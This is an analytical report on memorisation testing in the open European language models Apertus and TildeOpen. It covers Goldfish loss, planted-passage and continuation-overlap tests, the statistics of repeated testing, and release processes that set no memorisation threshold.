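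Testing a model before and after a change shows how the change affected memorisation. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) compares EuroLLM with AMALIA, a version trained further on Portuguese web pages. AMALIA's developers gave each model the first half of a document and compared its continuation with the second half. The two models had similar scores, which suggests that the extra training added little memorisation. In over 99% of the samples, no more than six consecutive words matched, but this doesn't show how much the model copied in the rest.

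Repeated testing also gives a bad model more chances to pass. If the true rate is exactly one in 100,000, a sample of 300,000 passages has a 5% chance of producing no matches. If the developer tests three times and its changes between tests have no effect, the chance that at least one test produces no matches is 14%. A developer that plans for three tests can keep this overall chance at 5% by using about 410,000 passages in each.

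### How Apertus and TildeOpen handled it

Two European projects tested memorisation in models whose weights they published. Apertus is a family of open models from the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe training the first versions, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, using a method called Goldfish loss. In ordinary training, the model learns to predict every token of a passage. Goldfish loss skips about 2% of them, so the model never learns to predict those tokens from that passage. The 50 tokens before each token determine whether it is skipped, so every exact copy of the passage has the same gaps.

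To test the method, they planted passages from Project Gutenberg, a collection of mostly old books, between 1 and 128 times each in the training data. They then prompted the base models with up to 5,000 tokens of a passage and compared the next 500 tokens of output with the original. Their main score was the share of the original that reappeared in the same order, with gaps allowed. For the 70B model with greedy decoding, the average was 0.188 for passages planted 128 times and 0.178 for unplanted passages. The greedy outputs often got stuck in loops, which could have hidden memorisation, so the researchers also tried random sampling. This made the outputs as varied as the original text, and the scores stayed just as low.

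This is good evidence that Goldfish loss works on exact copies, because the test included a matched comparison and repeated the text far more than most text is repeated in training. But 22 of the 10,672 passages scored at least 0.7. All of them came from famous works, such as Shakespeare's plays and the Bible, which also appeared elsewhere in the training data. Web copies often had different line breaks, which changed the choice of skipped tokens, so the model could learn from one copy the tokens it skipped in another. A popular modern novel that circulated in several formats could be memorised in the same way. The researchers also scored generated text instead of calculating generation probabilities, so their results are weaker evidence about what an attacker could extract with 100,000 attempts.

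The release decision does not appear to have depended on the memorisation result. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report finding no issue that would have justified a delay, but they were referring to manual tests for other harms, such as help with weapons and medical disinformation. They set no memorisation limit that the model had to meet.

The next version, Apertus 1.5, had a more formal release process. CSCS (2026) announced it on July 24, and its technical report followed in October. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) explain that a single severe and likely risk could block the release. For several harms, they also tested copies of the model from which they had removed the refusals, a sensible precaution for published weights. But they marked privacy and intellectual property "Mitigated by Design", citing data filtering and Goldfish loss, rather than listing them among the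 risks they had evaluated, and they reported no new memorisation test.

By then, the 8B model had trained on about 4 trillion more tokens, and the 70B model on 2 trillion. The earlier test is a reason to expect Goldfish loss to work again, but it was not run on the released system.

Correcting a leak in Apertus would be slow. The model card, Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, states that the project provides no output filter. Swiss AI instead responds to deletion requests by updating its data filters and releasing new weights at least twice a year. It advises users to download the new weights every six months, but those who don't will keep the old ones.

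TildeOpen is a 30-billion-parameter model from the Latvian company Tilde, covering 34 European languages. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026), in *TildeOpen LLM*, tried to prevent memorisation by removing duplicates and showing the model each document at most 2.5 times on average. They also replaced email addresses, phone numbers and card numbers with invented ones. They then gave the model the first half of each of 965 documents from the last part of the training data and compared its continuation with the second half. Most continuations used different wording from the original.

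They inspected the 51 documents with the highest overlap. Of these, 23 were translations paired with their originals and 13 were code, both of which are fairly predictable. The model also reproduced some boilerplate verbatim from English and French web pages. One Estonian medical text appeared three times in the Estonian data and twice more among the translations, so the limit on repetition had not worked for every document. Such cases are a good reason to run the test even on carefully filtered data.

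Bergmanis and colleagues concluded that the risk of verbatim reproduction "is low", and cited this result when explaining how they followed the EU's code of practice. Their evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. Even if none of the 965 documents had shown any memorisation, the upper limit on the share of all documents memorised would have been about 0.3%. They had no unseen documents for comparison, and a score for half a document could easily miss one copied sentence. Like the Apertus team, they published no threshold that would have stopped the release.
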